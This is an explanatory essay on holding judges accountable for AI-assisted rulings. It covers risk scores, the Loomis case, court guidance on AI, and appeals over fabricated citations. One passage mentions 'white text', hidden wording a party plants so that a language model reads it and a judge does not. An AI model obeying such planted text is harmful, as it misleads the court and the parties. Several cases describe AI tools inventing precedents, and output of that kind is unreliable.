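# Holding judges accountable for AI-assisted rulings: responsibility, training, certification and cost

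## Courtroom AI systems and why judges cannot check them

Courts in the United States and some other countries use decision-support systems, which give a judge a score, summary, recommendation or draft but leave the decision to the judge. Some of these systems are short formulas that fit on a sheet of paper. Others run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The judge who signs a ruling is legally responsible for it, whatever software contributed to it, but most judges have no practical way to examine that software. The obvious remedies are training for judges and outside certification of the systems, and both cost money.

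The difficulty is easiest to see at a bail hearing, where a judge decides whether a person just arrested will wait for trial at home or in jail. Suppose police found the defendant, 21-year-old Mr Hale, driving a stolen car. A short report on the judge's desk gives him 4 out of 6 for the risk of missing court, 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and no warning flag for violence. The judge has a few minutes to hear the prosecutor and the public defender and decide. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed pretrial hearings in Illinois in late 2023 and found median lengths of 4 to 7 minutes in the four counties they compared. Hearings in which prosecutors asked for detention took longer, with medians of 10 to 30 minutes.

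### Risk scores

Hale's three results come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American risk score. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to miss court or be rearrested. The foundation Arnold Ventures built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Each fact carries points, and facts that had a stronger link with the outcome carry more. Software adds up the points because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid official scoring by hand. The same rules also require courts to show the judge all nine facts alongside the three results.

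Anyone can still recalculate Hale's numbers, because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists all the points. A dash means the fact does not affect that result.

| Hale's record | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
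| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed court date | 0 | – | – |
| No past sentence to jail or prison | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result on the report** | **4 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **no flag** |

The judge can check both the arithmetic and the facts, and a wrong fact can change the score substantially. If prosecutors had dropped Hale's pending charge a week before the arrest but the court's database still listed it, his correct total for new arrest would be 4 points instead of 7, and his score would be 3 instead of 5. His lawyer could catch that error during the hearing. But nobody in the courtroom could explain why a pending charge is worth three points and a missed court date only one, or show that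 those weights are valid for people arrested in this county.

It is not obvious what a risk score of 5 means, because it is a position on a scale and the judge needs a probability. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's leaflet *Public Safety Assessment*, which Fresno County in California publishes, gives success rates for two low scores, 89% for a score of 1 for missing court and 85% for a score of 2 for new arrest. Many risk scores offer only a label. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which mock jurors who heard the words "high risk" greatly overestimated the probability behind them.

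Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each court system writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release, and that judges can depart from it. Judges do depart from low scores. WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026) reports that a reform group's volunteers watched 167 detention hearings in Chicago. About 30% of the defendants had low scores, and judges jailed or electronically monitored 80% of those. The chief judge's office replied that judges were using the discretion the law gives them. Prosecutors had asked for detention in these hearings, so the low-scoring defendants were probably not typical.

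### Language-model tools

A language-model tool runs on a model that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time, not on a list of points. The user gives it the case file and an instruction, and the same model will produce a timeline, a research memo or a draft order, depending on the request. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uploads the parties' filings and gets back a chronology that would take a clerk between 30 minutes and an hour. In an age discrimination case, he might ask for every statement that appears discriminatory. Sometimes he has the tool draft the ruling after he has reached his decision. In a survey he co-wrote, more than 60% of the 112 federal judges had used such a tool at least once in their work.

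Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe one AI system in unusual detail in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They built it at Stanford with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County for debt cases in which the defendant never responded and the creditor asks to win by default. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average about 55 pages.

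The software first turns the scanned pages into text and stores them page by page in a searchable database. For each requirement, such as proof of the date of the last payment, a search retrieves the 4 or 10 most relevant pages. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables that relate to the requirement. Ordinary text-matching software then looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model uses the remaining material to write a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and a short explanation. The reviewer gets both, along with the quotations and a link to the page each quotation came from.

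The matching step removes the citations that language models sometimes invent, but it cannot guarantee that the model picked the right passage or drew the right conclusion from it. Commercial research tools also link their answers to sources, yet Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their products have improved considerably since.

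### What an audit would need

An audit is an examination of a system's data, code, outputs and records by someone able to find its faults. A full audit starts with the training data. For the PSA, an auditor would want to know which courts supplied the 750,000 cases, when, and how each court recorded a missed hearing. The auditor then examines the code or model itself. The PSA's model is a public list of points. GPT-4.1 is a vast set of numerical weights that OpenAI does not release.

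The auditor also needs validation results, which come from testing a system's outputs against known outcomes, ideally in the court where judges will use it. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) compared scores from arrests in one Illinois county between January 2016 and January 2020 with what the released defendants went on to do. The share who were arrested again rose by roughly the same amount with each step up the scale, with possible minor departures in the middle. The comparison unavoidably leaves out people whom judges kept in jail, because they had no chance to miss court or reoffend.

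A good result in one place and year may not hold in others. Moore and colleagues point out that a score can be free of racial bias in one city and biased in another, and that a new diversion programme can lower real risk without changing the score. They note that California requires an audit of pretrial risk scores every three years, and they want other states to do the same.

A language-model tool can't be tested against rearrests, so people must establish the right answers by hand. Worledge and colleagues had three law students check each case separately and took the majority view. On cases held back from development, their assistant on its own agreed with that view between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. Few suppliers offer anything comparable. Learned Hand, a company whose tool drafts memos and tentative rulings for judges in Los Angeles, tests for accuracy and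 bias but had published no results when LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* appeared.

Finally, an auditor needs logs showing which version of the system ran, what input it received, what it returned, and what the judge did next. Without them, nobody can reconstruct a ruling a year later. In *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*, Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2023) ask whether an algorithm, a human or some combination made the decision, and whether the record is good enough for an appeal. Court policies often require much less. LAist reports that the Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document.

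How much an audit can find depends on the auditor's access to the system. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, in which the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and internal test results. They conclude that black-box testing alone cannot reveal enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and adds that the same test will work on many different systems, even after a developer changes the model's design. The two positions are compatible. Black-box testing is worthwhile for a court, but the court should not give too much weight to a pass.

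A judge at a hearing usually doesn't even have black-box access. The report on Hale is one output about one person. To learn anything about the system, the judge would need thousands of outputs and the outcome that followed each one.

### Three obstacles and their remedies

In a 2016 article, the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three causes of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model itself. People often call all such systems "black boxes" without distinguishing these causes, but a remedy for one does little for the others.

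Trade secrecy is the most straightforward reason judges cannot check these systems. The supplier could explain the system but chooses not to, as with the sentencing score in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, so somebody with legal or commercial power has to compel disclosure. Moore and colleagues argue that a court should refuse to buy a system unless the supplier explains its logic and allows independent tests. They consider publishing the source code neither necessary nor sufficient. Disclosure need not be public. *Article 74* of the EU AI Act entitles national authorities to full access to the documentation and data sets behind high-risk systems, and to the source code on a reasoned request if they need it to assess whether the system complies. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) explains that software that helps judges establish facts or apply the law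 will generally count as high-risk.

Disclosure does not help a judge who cannot interpret what is disclosed. The PSA's formula is public and simple, but a judge may still read a score of 5 as "will probably reoffend", or fail to ask whether the local success rates are based on fifty people or five thousand. The remedy is education and better reports. Baker and colleagues set a modest goal for that education, which is for judges and litigators "to know enough about AI to ask the right questions". Suppliers can help by replacing labels with probabilities and stating how uncertain each estimate is.

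A judge with a statistics degree and a complete copy of a large language model's weights could not trace how the model got from a debt file to the words "Not Satisfied", and neither could the engineers who built it. The model will give a fluent explanation if asked, but Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such explanations do not necessarily match the process that led to the output.

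Courts can work around this complexity in three ways. They can choose a simpler system where one exists, which is possible for bail but not for legal research, because a points-based checklist cannot write a memo. They can test outputs in bulk against known answers. Or they can require outputs that a person can verify directly, which is why the Los Angeles debt tool provides quotations and page links. A reviewer who finds the payment date on the linked page does not need to know how the model located it. This approach works much less well for a claim that no relevant precedent exists, because there is no page to check.

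A single product can present all three obstacles. Learned Hand's tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so even if the company disclosed everything it had, it could probably say little about how those models were trained.

### What it means for a judge to be accountable

Opacity matters in court because judges must account for their decisions. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

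In a bail ruling, the judge is the actor. The main forum is the court that hears the appeal, and a judicial conduct commission is another. Opening a hearing to the public or putting a formula online does not by itself make the general public a forum. Bovens treats transparency only as a precondition of accountability, because it does not guarantee scrutiny by any particular body.

Judges explain their rulings by stating reasons, but courts have not always required them to. In the four Illinois counties that Stemen and Griffin observed before a 2023 reform, judges gave no reasons for between 49% and 88% of bond decisions. An appeal court reviewing such a decision could not tell whether a risk score had decided it or played no part. After the reform, judges gave reasons in every detention case that the researchers observed.

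Judgment, in Bovens's sense, is the appeal court's decision to uphold or overturn the ruling. The consequences range from reversal to discipline and can be informal, such as damage to the judge's reputation. For Bovens, consequences don't have to follow, but they must be possible, or the judge would only be supplying information.

Suppose the judge detains Hale and gives the 5 as a reason. She can answer for confirming the pending charge, for the weight she gave the score, and for anything else she considered. If the appeal judges ask why a pending charge counts for three points, she cannot tell them, and the printout in the file does not include the reason. The developer might be able to explain, but it is not a party and has no duty to answer to the appeal court. Bovens's actor can be an organisation as well as a person, so a supplier or a court administration could owe its own account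 to a regulator or to the court that bought the system, but only if a statute or contract requires it.

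## The rule that the judge remains responsible

Courts that issue guidance on AI nearly always repeat the rule that judges are responsible for everything issued in their name. The rule is older than AI. A judge who signs a ruling that a clerk drafted is responsible for the clerk's mistakes, because only the judge has the power to decide the case.

### What the guidance requires

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) states that judges in England and Wales are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". They must check any information from an AI tool before using it, read the underlying documents themselves, and discuss with their clerks and assistants how those staff use AI. The guidance advises against using AI for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently. It also covers "white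 text", which is wording that a party hides in a document so that a language model will read it but a person will not. A judge misled by white text would still be responsible for the result.

English judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, and the guidance makes no exception for AI. An appeal court may therefore not know that AI produced part of a judgment. This matters little if the error is an invented precedent, because anyone can check whether the case exists, but it matters more if an AI summary left out part of a witness's evidence, since nobody reading the judgment would know to look for the gap.

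Quebec's courts wrote stricter guidelines, partly in response to a ruling that cited non-existent cases. The newspaper La Presse reported on the ruling in March, and the false citations raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI (CFJC Today, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, 2026). On 31 August the province's chief judges signed the *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which apply to all four levels of court. Under the guidelines, the judge remains entirely responsible for the reasoning, the facts, every citation and the consequences of using the tool, and "no error can be attributed to the tool used" (CFJC Today's translation).

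The Quebec guidelines also limit what judges should give to AI. A tool may list what a witness said, in order and with a source for each statement, but only the judge should decide which statements matter. Judges should not have AI draft any of the reasoning in a ruling. The Texas judge who sometimes has a tool write the ruling after he has decided would exceed these limits. An optional checklist includes whether judges formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. That record could be valuable on appeal, although the guidelines do not require judges to produce it. The courts' announcement, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes the whole document as recommendations.

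Elsewhere in Canada the principle is much the same. *AI will not be judging you*, by the law firm Torys, says that under the Canadian Judicial Council's national guidelines, AI cannot take over judges' exclusive responsibility for decisions. Eleven courts told the magazine Canadian Lawyer that those guidelines shape how their judges use generative AI. The principle also applies to private decision-makers. According to The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitration award that cited non-existent precedents, because the arbitrator could not delegate his power to decide to anyone else, least of all a language model.

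### State v. Loomis

Such guidance doesn't settle whether a judge may use a score whose supplier keeps the method secret. The leading American decision on that question is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report that the judge ordered included results from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS used his criminal file and an interview to rate his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from 1 to 10, and all three ratings were high. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant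 to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

The prosecutor urged the judge to use the COMPAS risk scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision), and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

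Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he could not test the accuracy of COMPAS because Northpointe kept how it weighed each factor a trade secret. He also objected that COMPAS describes groups, whereas a sentence must fit the individual, and that it took his sex into account. His expert, David Thompson, pointed out that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

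The court rejected all these arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and check the 21 questions and answers about his record on which they were partly based. In an earlier case, *Gardner v. Florida*, the US Supreme Court had rejected a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence never saw, but Loomis and his judge saw the same COMPAS report. This also means that the judge knew as little about the method as Loomis did.

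The court expected judges to weigh the score, which was based on group data, against everything else they knew about the person. Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases. Men reoffend more often than women, so the court thought a score that ignored sex would misclassify both. Loomis had not brought a separate equal protection claim, which might have been harder to answer.

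A Wisconsin judge may therefore consider COMPAS at sentencing, within limits. The score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or the severity of the sentence. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must list these limits in writing, along with five cautions:

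- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can pick out high-risk groups, but they cannot show that a particular person is high-risk.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The comparison group is national, nobody has yet validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population, and any such tool needs constant monitoring as populations change.
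- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Loomis's judge had seen none of these cautions, only the limits that the corrections department had put in the report. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the sentence. The judge had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. That conclusion is generous, because at sentencing he named the score among his reasons for refusing probation. It also depends on the judge's own account of what influenced him, which he gave after Loomis had challenged the sentence.

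Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, so that an appeal court had something to review. She also objected that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe when the court "needed all the help it could get," since lawyers for both sides had been able to explain very little about how COMPAS worked.

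The written cautions have a weakness, whatever experiments show about their effect on judges. A judge who reads them learns that COMPAS may overstate the risk for minority offenders, but not by how much or whether it has done so for the defendant. The judge can correct for this only by giving the score less weight, and has no basis for choosing how much less.

### Rulings from Colombia and the European Union

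Colombia's Constitutional Court expects judges to know considerably more about their tools. The case, Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), began when a mother asked her autistic son's health insurer to waive his fees and pay for transport to therapy. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld a ruling in the boy's favour, and included in his judgment several questions he had asked ChatGPT 3.5, with its answers. The Constitutional Court had to determine whether the judge or ChatGPT had decided the case.

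The court found that the judge had made his decision before he consulted ChatGPT, so there was no breach of due process. It relied on the order of his judgment, which set out the legal rules, the relevant precedent and the outcome before the chatbot's answers. But that order is weak evidence of how he worked, since a judge who asked ChatGPT first could still put its answers last. As in *Loomis*, the court upheld the ruling because it accepted the judge's account of his own reasoning.

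The court's criticism of the judge matters more for future cases. He had disclosed his use of ChatGPT only partially and had included information that was not entirely accurate, according to the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which the court ordered to circulate the ruling to every judge in the country. Judges who use AI in a decision must tell the parties, explain how the system works and why they needed it, show that they know how to use it, and verify its output. A ruling is invalid if an AI system makes the decision without a judge's own assessment.

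A Colombian judge must also make sure that the system's training data are recent, sufficient and relevant to Colombia. No judge can do that for ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. Taken literally, the duty would rule out every commercial chatbot, but the court allowed judges to put descriptive questions to general-purpose tools, though not questions about how to resolve a case. It also encouraged the judiciary to develop its own specialised system.

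The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with secrecy more directly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency claimed trade secrecy and told her little except that it had given certain personal data equal weight. The information it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

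The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not use either to contest the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), gives a more useful example, which is telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

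This right does not extend to a bail hearing, because it covers decisions that a machine makes alone and comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not govern the work of criminal courts. The European procedure would still suit criminal cases well, because someone independent has to examine a method before it can stay secret. In Wisconsin, Northpointe could keep its method from everyone as long as the report carried a warning.

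### Blame without knowledge or control

People usually accept blame as fair only when the person blamed knew enough about what was happening and could have done something about it. In a 2004 article on the "responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied that condition to machines that learn from data. The operator of an ordinary machine who follows the manual can pass the blame for a fault to the manufacturer. But a machine that learns follows rules that its manufacturer did not write and cannot fully predict. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer then has the knowledge and control that blame requires, so it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible when the machine causes harm.

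Matthias was writing about machines that act on their own. With a risk score, a judge always makes the decision to detain, so a court can easily find someone to hold responsible, but it may choose the wrong person. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them about an open valve.

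The Quebec rule that no error can be attributed to the tool closely fits her description. The rule is sensible for an invented citation, because the judge could have looked it up. Applied to a risk score with badly chosen weights, it would hold the judge responsible for an error she had no means of finding, while the company that made the error would not be held accountable.

The best reply is that the judge answers for how she used the score, not for how it was designed. She chose to rely on it in this case, she could check some of what went into it, and she can state how much weight she gave it. She knows about and controls each of these things, so she meets Matthias's condition and can fairly be criticised if she does them badly. Similarly, doctors answer for prescribing a drug to a particular patient at a particular dose, and few people expect them to have run the clinical trial. That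 division of responsibility works in medicine because somebody did run the trial and a regulator examined the results.

This reply assumes a choice that judges do not always have. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that Kentucky requires sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk assessment, and that Ohio's corrections department must select a single tool for the state. It would be unfair to ask a Kentucky judge why she looked at the score, but she can still explain why she followed it.

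### The reply applied to Mr Hale

Suppose again that the judge detains Hale and cites his score of 5 out of 6 for new arrest as one of her reasons. The most useful thing she can check is the pending charge, and asking the prosecutor about it takes less than a minute. If she doesn't ask, and the database is out of date, she is responsible for the resulting mistake even though a machine added up the score.

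Her statement of weight is harder to get right. She might write that she is detaining Hale because he already had a case pending, missed a court date last year, and has a high risk score. That would count the same facts twice, since the pending charge and the missed court date account for 4 of the 7 points behind the score. The judge in *Loomis* may have done something similar. He described COMPAS as reinforcing what he had already concluded from Loomis's history and offences, although the score rested largely on criminal history. A score computed from facts the judge already has can help her weigh them consistently, but it cannot corroborate them as independent evidence would.

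With the PSA, a judge can avoid this error because the points are public. She can see which facts produced the 5, rely on the score for those, and add only what it leaves out, such as whether Hale has a job or a relative who will bring him to court. She can also tell Hale that he would have scored 3 without the pending charge, which is the sort of explanation the Court of Justice recommended for credit scores.

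Suppose a researcher later discovers that the PSA overstates the risk for young men in this county. The judge could not have detected that from the bench, and blaming her for it would make her a moral crumple zone. It would still be fair to criticize her for treating the 5 as reliable if she knew that nobody had validated the score locally. The developer, or the court administration that adopted the PSA without testing it, is responsible for the underlying error, and the reply does not cover how to hold either of them accountable.

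The reply also assumes that the judge has enough time. In a hearing of a few minutes, she can confirm one charge, but she probably can't work through nine facts, look for local success rates and write a careful account of the weight she gave the score. The rule holds her responsible for all of this without giving her more time to do it.

If a secret score replaced the PSA, the judge could no longer do most of this. She could still confirm that the pending charge was real, but she could not tell whether it had raised Hale's score by three levels or not at all, so she would not know whether an error mattered. She also could not tell which of her other reasons the score already included. She would remain responsible for choosing to rely on the score, but would lack the information she needed to choose sensibly.

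### The case for excluding closed systems

This is why some writers think courts should not use such systems when someone's liberty is at stake. Moore and colleagues compare an opaque system to an accuser the defendant cannot face and a witness the defence cannot cross-examine. They accept proprietary secrecy for recommending films or translating speech, but not for bail, sentencing or parole. They also think the public may demand to know why a developer chose particular factors and weights, not only what the weights are. MacKenzie (2026), a retired judge, reaches the same conclusion in *Five Guardrails Every Court Needs for AI*. He wants courts' contracts with suppliers to require disclosure, audit rights and access for the defence.

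The argument is strongest from the defendant's point of view. A judge's willingness to take responsibility doesn't help Hale challenge the score at the hearing. He needs to explain why the score is wrong, but if the method is secret, he can dispute only the inputs. An appeal doesn't help, because the appeal judges can't see the method either.

There is little sign that secret risk scores predict much better than open ones, an advantage that might make secrecy tolerable. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. The PSA is public, and courts use it widely. A court that gives up a secret risk score can therefore adopt an open one instead of going back to unaided intuition.

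Experience with other forensic software suggests that closed systems can hide serious faults for a long time. Moore and colleagues report that programs for analysing DNA evidence had featured in thousands of cases before independent studies found important flaws in them. A judge in one of those cases could have followed all the guidance on personal responsibility and still had no way to discover the flaws.

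Idaho made part of this position law in 2019 with a statute on pretrial risk assessment. Under the statute, the public can inspect the records of how a tool was built and validated, and defendants can see the calculations and data behind their own scores. MacKenzie emphasises that suppliers cannot use trade secrecy to avoid disclosure, and he wants every state to copy the law. Hale's lawyer could use it to obtain any records that explain why a pending charge is worth three points, but would still need an expert to interpret them. The statute would not have helped Loomis, because it covers pretrial tools and he was challenging a sentence.

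An appeal court can demand reasons from a judge and reverse her if they are bad, but it can't check a formula it isn't allowed to see. Defenders of closed tools can fairly point out that nobody can inspect a judge's intuition either. The Wisconsin court made a version of this argument when it observed that judges and corrections officers often settle questions of treatment and supervision by intuition or habit. But wherever an open score is available, the closed tool should be compared with that score rather than with a judge's intuition.

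A better objection is that a ban could hurt defendants. The Wisconsin court approved COMPAS for identifying low-risk offenders who could safely avoid prison, among other uses, and a judge without that information may imprison them. An open score would address most of this concern. Until a court has one, it could let the defence introduce a closed score but bar the prosecution from doing so, because the danger lies in taking away someone's liberty on evidence they cannot contest.

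The hardest question for the strict position is how open a system has to be. Moore and colleagues demand intelligible logic and independent tests. A points-based risk score can offer both, but a large language model can't offer intelligible logic, even if its developer publishes everything. Their standard would rightly keep such a model from recommending that Hale be detained. Forbidding the same model from finding his missed court date in a long file and linking to the page would make less sense, since the judge can read the page herself and his lawyer can dispute what it records.

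## Appeals, discipline and lawsuits after a faulty assisted ruling

A judge who signs a faulty AI-assisted ruling may have to correct it or face a disciplinary complaint. A higher court may overturn the ruling, or the case may go to another judge. A person harmed by the ruling may also try to recover money from the judge or the state. Every row of this table describes the United States except the last, which describes Italy.

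| Route | Who can start it | What they must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Either party, or the judge | A mistake in the order | A corrected order |
| Appeal | The losing party | A legal error that matters to the result, usually one they raised at the time | The court upholds the ruling, reverses it or sends it back |
| Reassignment | A party, or the appeal court itself | The judge would struggle to start afresh, or would not appear fair | A different judge takes over |
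| Disciplinary complaint | Anyone | Misconduct, which a wrong decision alone does not prove | Training, reprimand, suspension or, rarely, removal |
| Suit against the judge | The person harmed | An act outside the judge's role, or a complete lack of jurisdiction | Damages, very rarely |
| Claim against the state | The person harmed, once appeals are over | Intent, gross negligence or a refusal to rule | The state pays and may recover part from the judge |

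### Correction and appeal

Asking the judge for a correction is the quickest remedy, but it only works if the judge is willing to look at the error. In *H.C. v. Contreras*, a California dispute over a protective order for a child, the trial judge relied on a fictitious case even though the opposing lawyer had promptly pointed out the errors (Volokh, 2026, *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*).

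An appeal court usually reviews the judge's ruling instead of hearing the case again. Where the law leaves a decision to the judge's discretion, the court asks whether she abused that discretion. A California court applied this test in March 2026 in *Campos v. Munoz*, a case involving invented precedents. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the opinion.

Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog that his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, had kept. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free and relied on two precedents, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*. *Twigg* does not exist and came from a Reddit article by a blogger and animal rescuer. *Teegarden* is real but has a different date and citation, and concerns financial support for a sick husband. A court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge,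 ruled against Torres and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. Torres's lawyer included both citations without checking them, and the commissioner signed the order.

The appeal court held that a judge who relies "in material part" on fictional cases abuses her discretion, even if she could have reached the same result with real ones. Torres still lost. He had forfeited his complaint about the citations because his own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected to them. The court also declined to consider his proposed new test for pet custody because he had supplied no transcript or agreed summary of the hearing. It fined Bonar $5,000, mainly because she had insisted that *Twigg* was real after Torres challenged it and had added more invented details to support it. It did not penalize the commissioner, who is now a Superior Court judge, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner,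 now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*.

Hannah Payne fared better in Georgia, where a court had sentenced her to life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had largely written the order denying Payne a new trial, which cited non-existent cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the trial judge signed it as drafted and that Payne's lawyer also missed the fake cases. The state's Supreme Court still vacated the order and told the judge to write a new one without help from either side. It also barred Leslie from appearing before it for six months. The outcomes most likely differed because Payne's opponent had drafted the faulty order, whereas Torres's own lawyer had drafted his.

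Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues for a simpler rule in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*. He thinks appeal courts should always reverse a ruling that cites fabricated authority, without asking whether the fabrication changed the result, because they cannot review reasoning based on cases that do not exist. This rule would give judges a strong reason to check citations. But it would also let a party put a fake case in a draft order and use it to overturn the ruling if they lost, so it would need an exception for cases like Torres's.

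### Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

In June 2025 a group of Mississippi teachers, students, parents and organisations challenged House Bill 1193, a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July the federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law while the court considered whether to block it for longer.

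*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors that the appeal court later identified in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). It also cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and claimed without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

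The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate removed the order from the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date. The state asked him to restore the first version as a superseded order, but he refused and called the inaccuracies "clerical". In August he issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the case is over, and incorporated the corrected order into it.

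Wingate explained the errors only after Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. In a letter for the court administration to pass on to Grassley, Wingate (2025) stated that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to summarise public information on the docket. An early draft then went onto the docket before the usual review. He attributed the errors to a lapse in human oversight and said he had taken action over the clerk's conduct. A second clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases. He wrote that he had removed the first order so that nobody would cite it in future.

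A skipped review may explain the first order, but it does not explain why the corrected order still cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July, but Wingate did not mention it in his letter.

The state appealed the injunction. Before the hearing, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, told lawyers to prepare to discuss reassigning the case, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. At the hearing on 31 August 2026, a judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not influenced Wingate's decision, as Brewer (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On 22 October the court vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another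 judge. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

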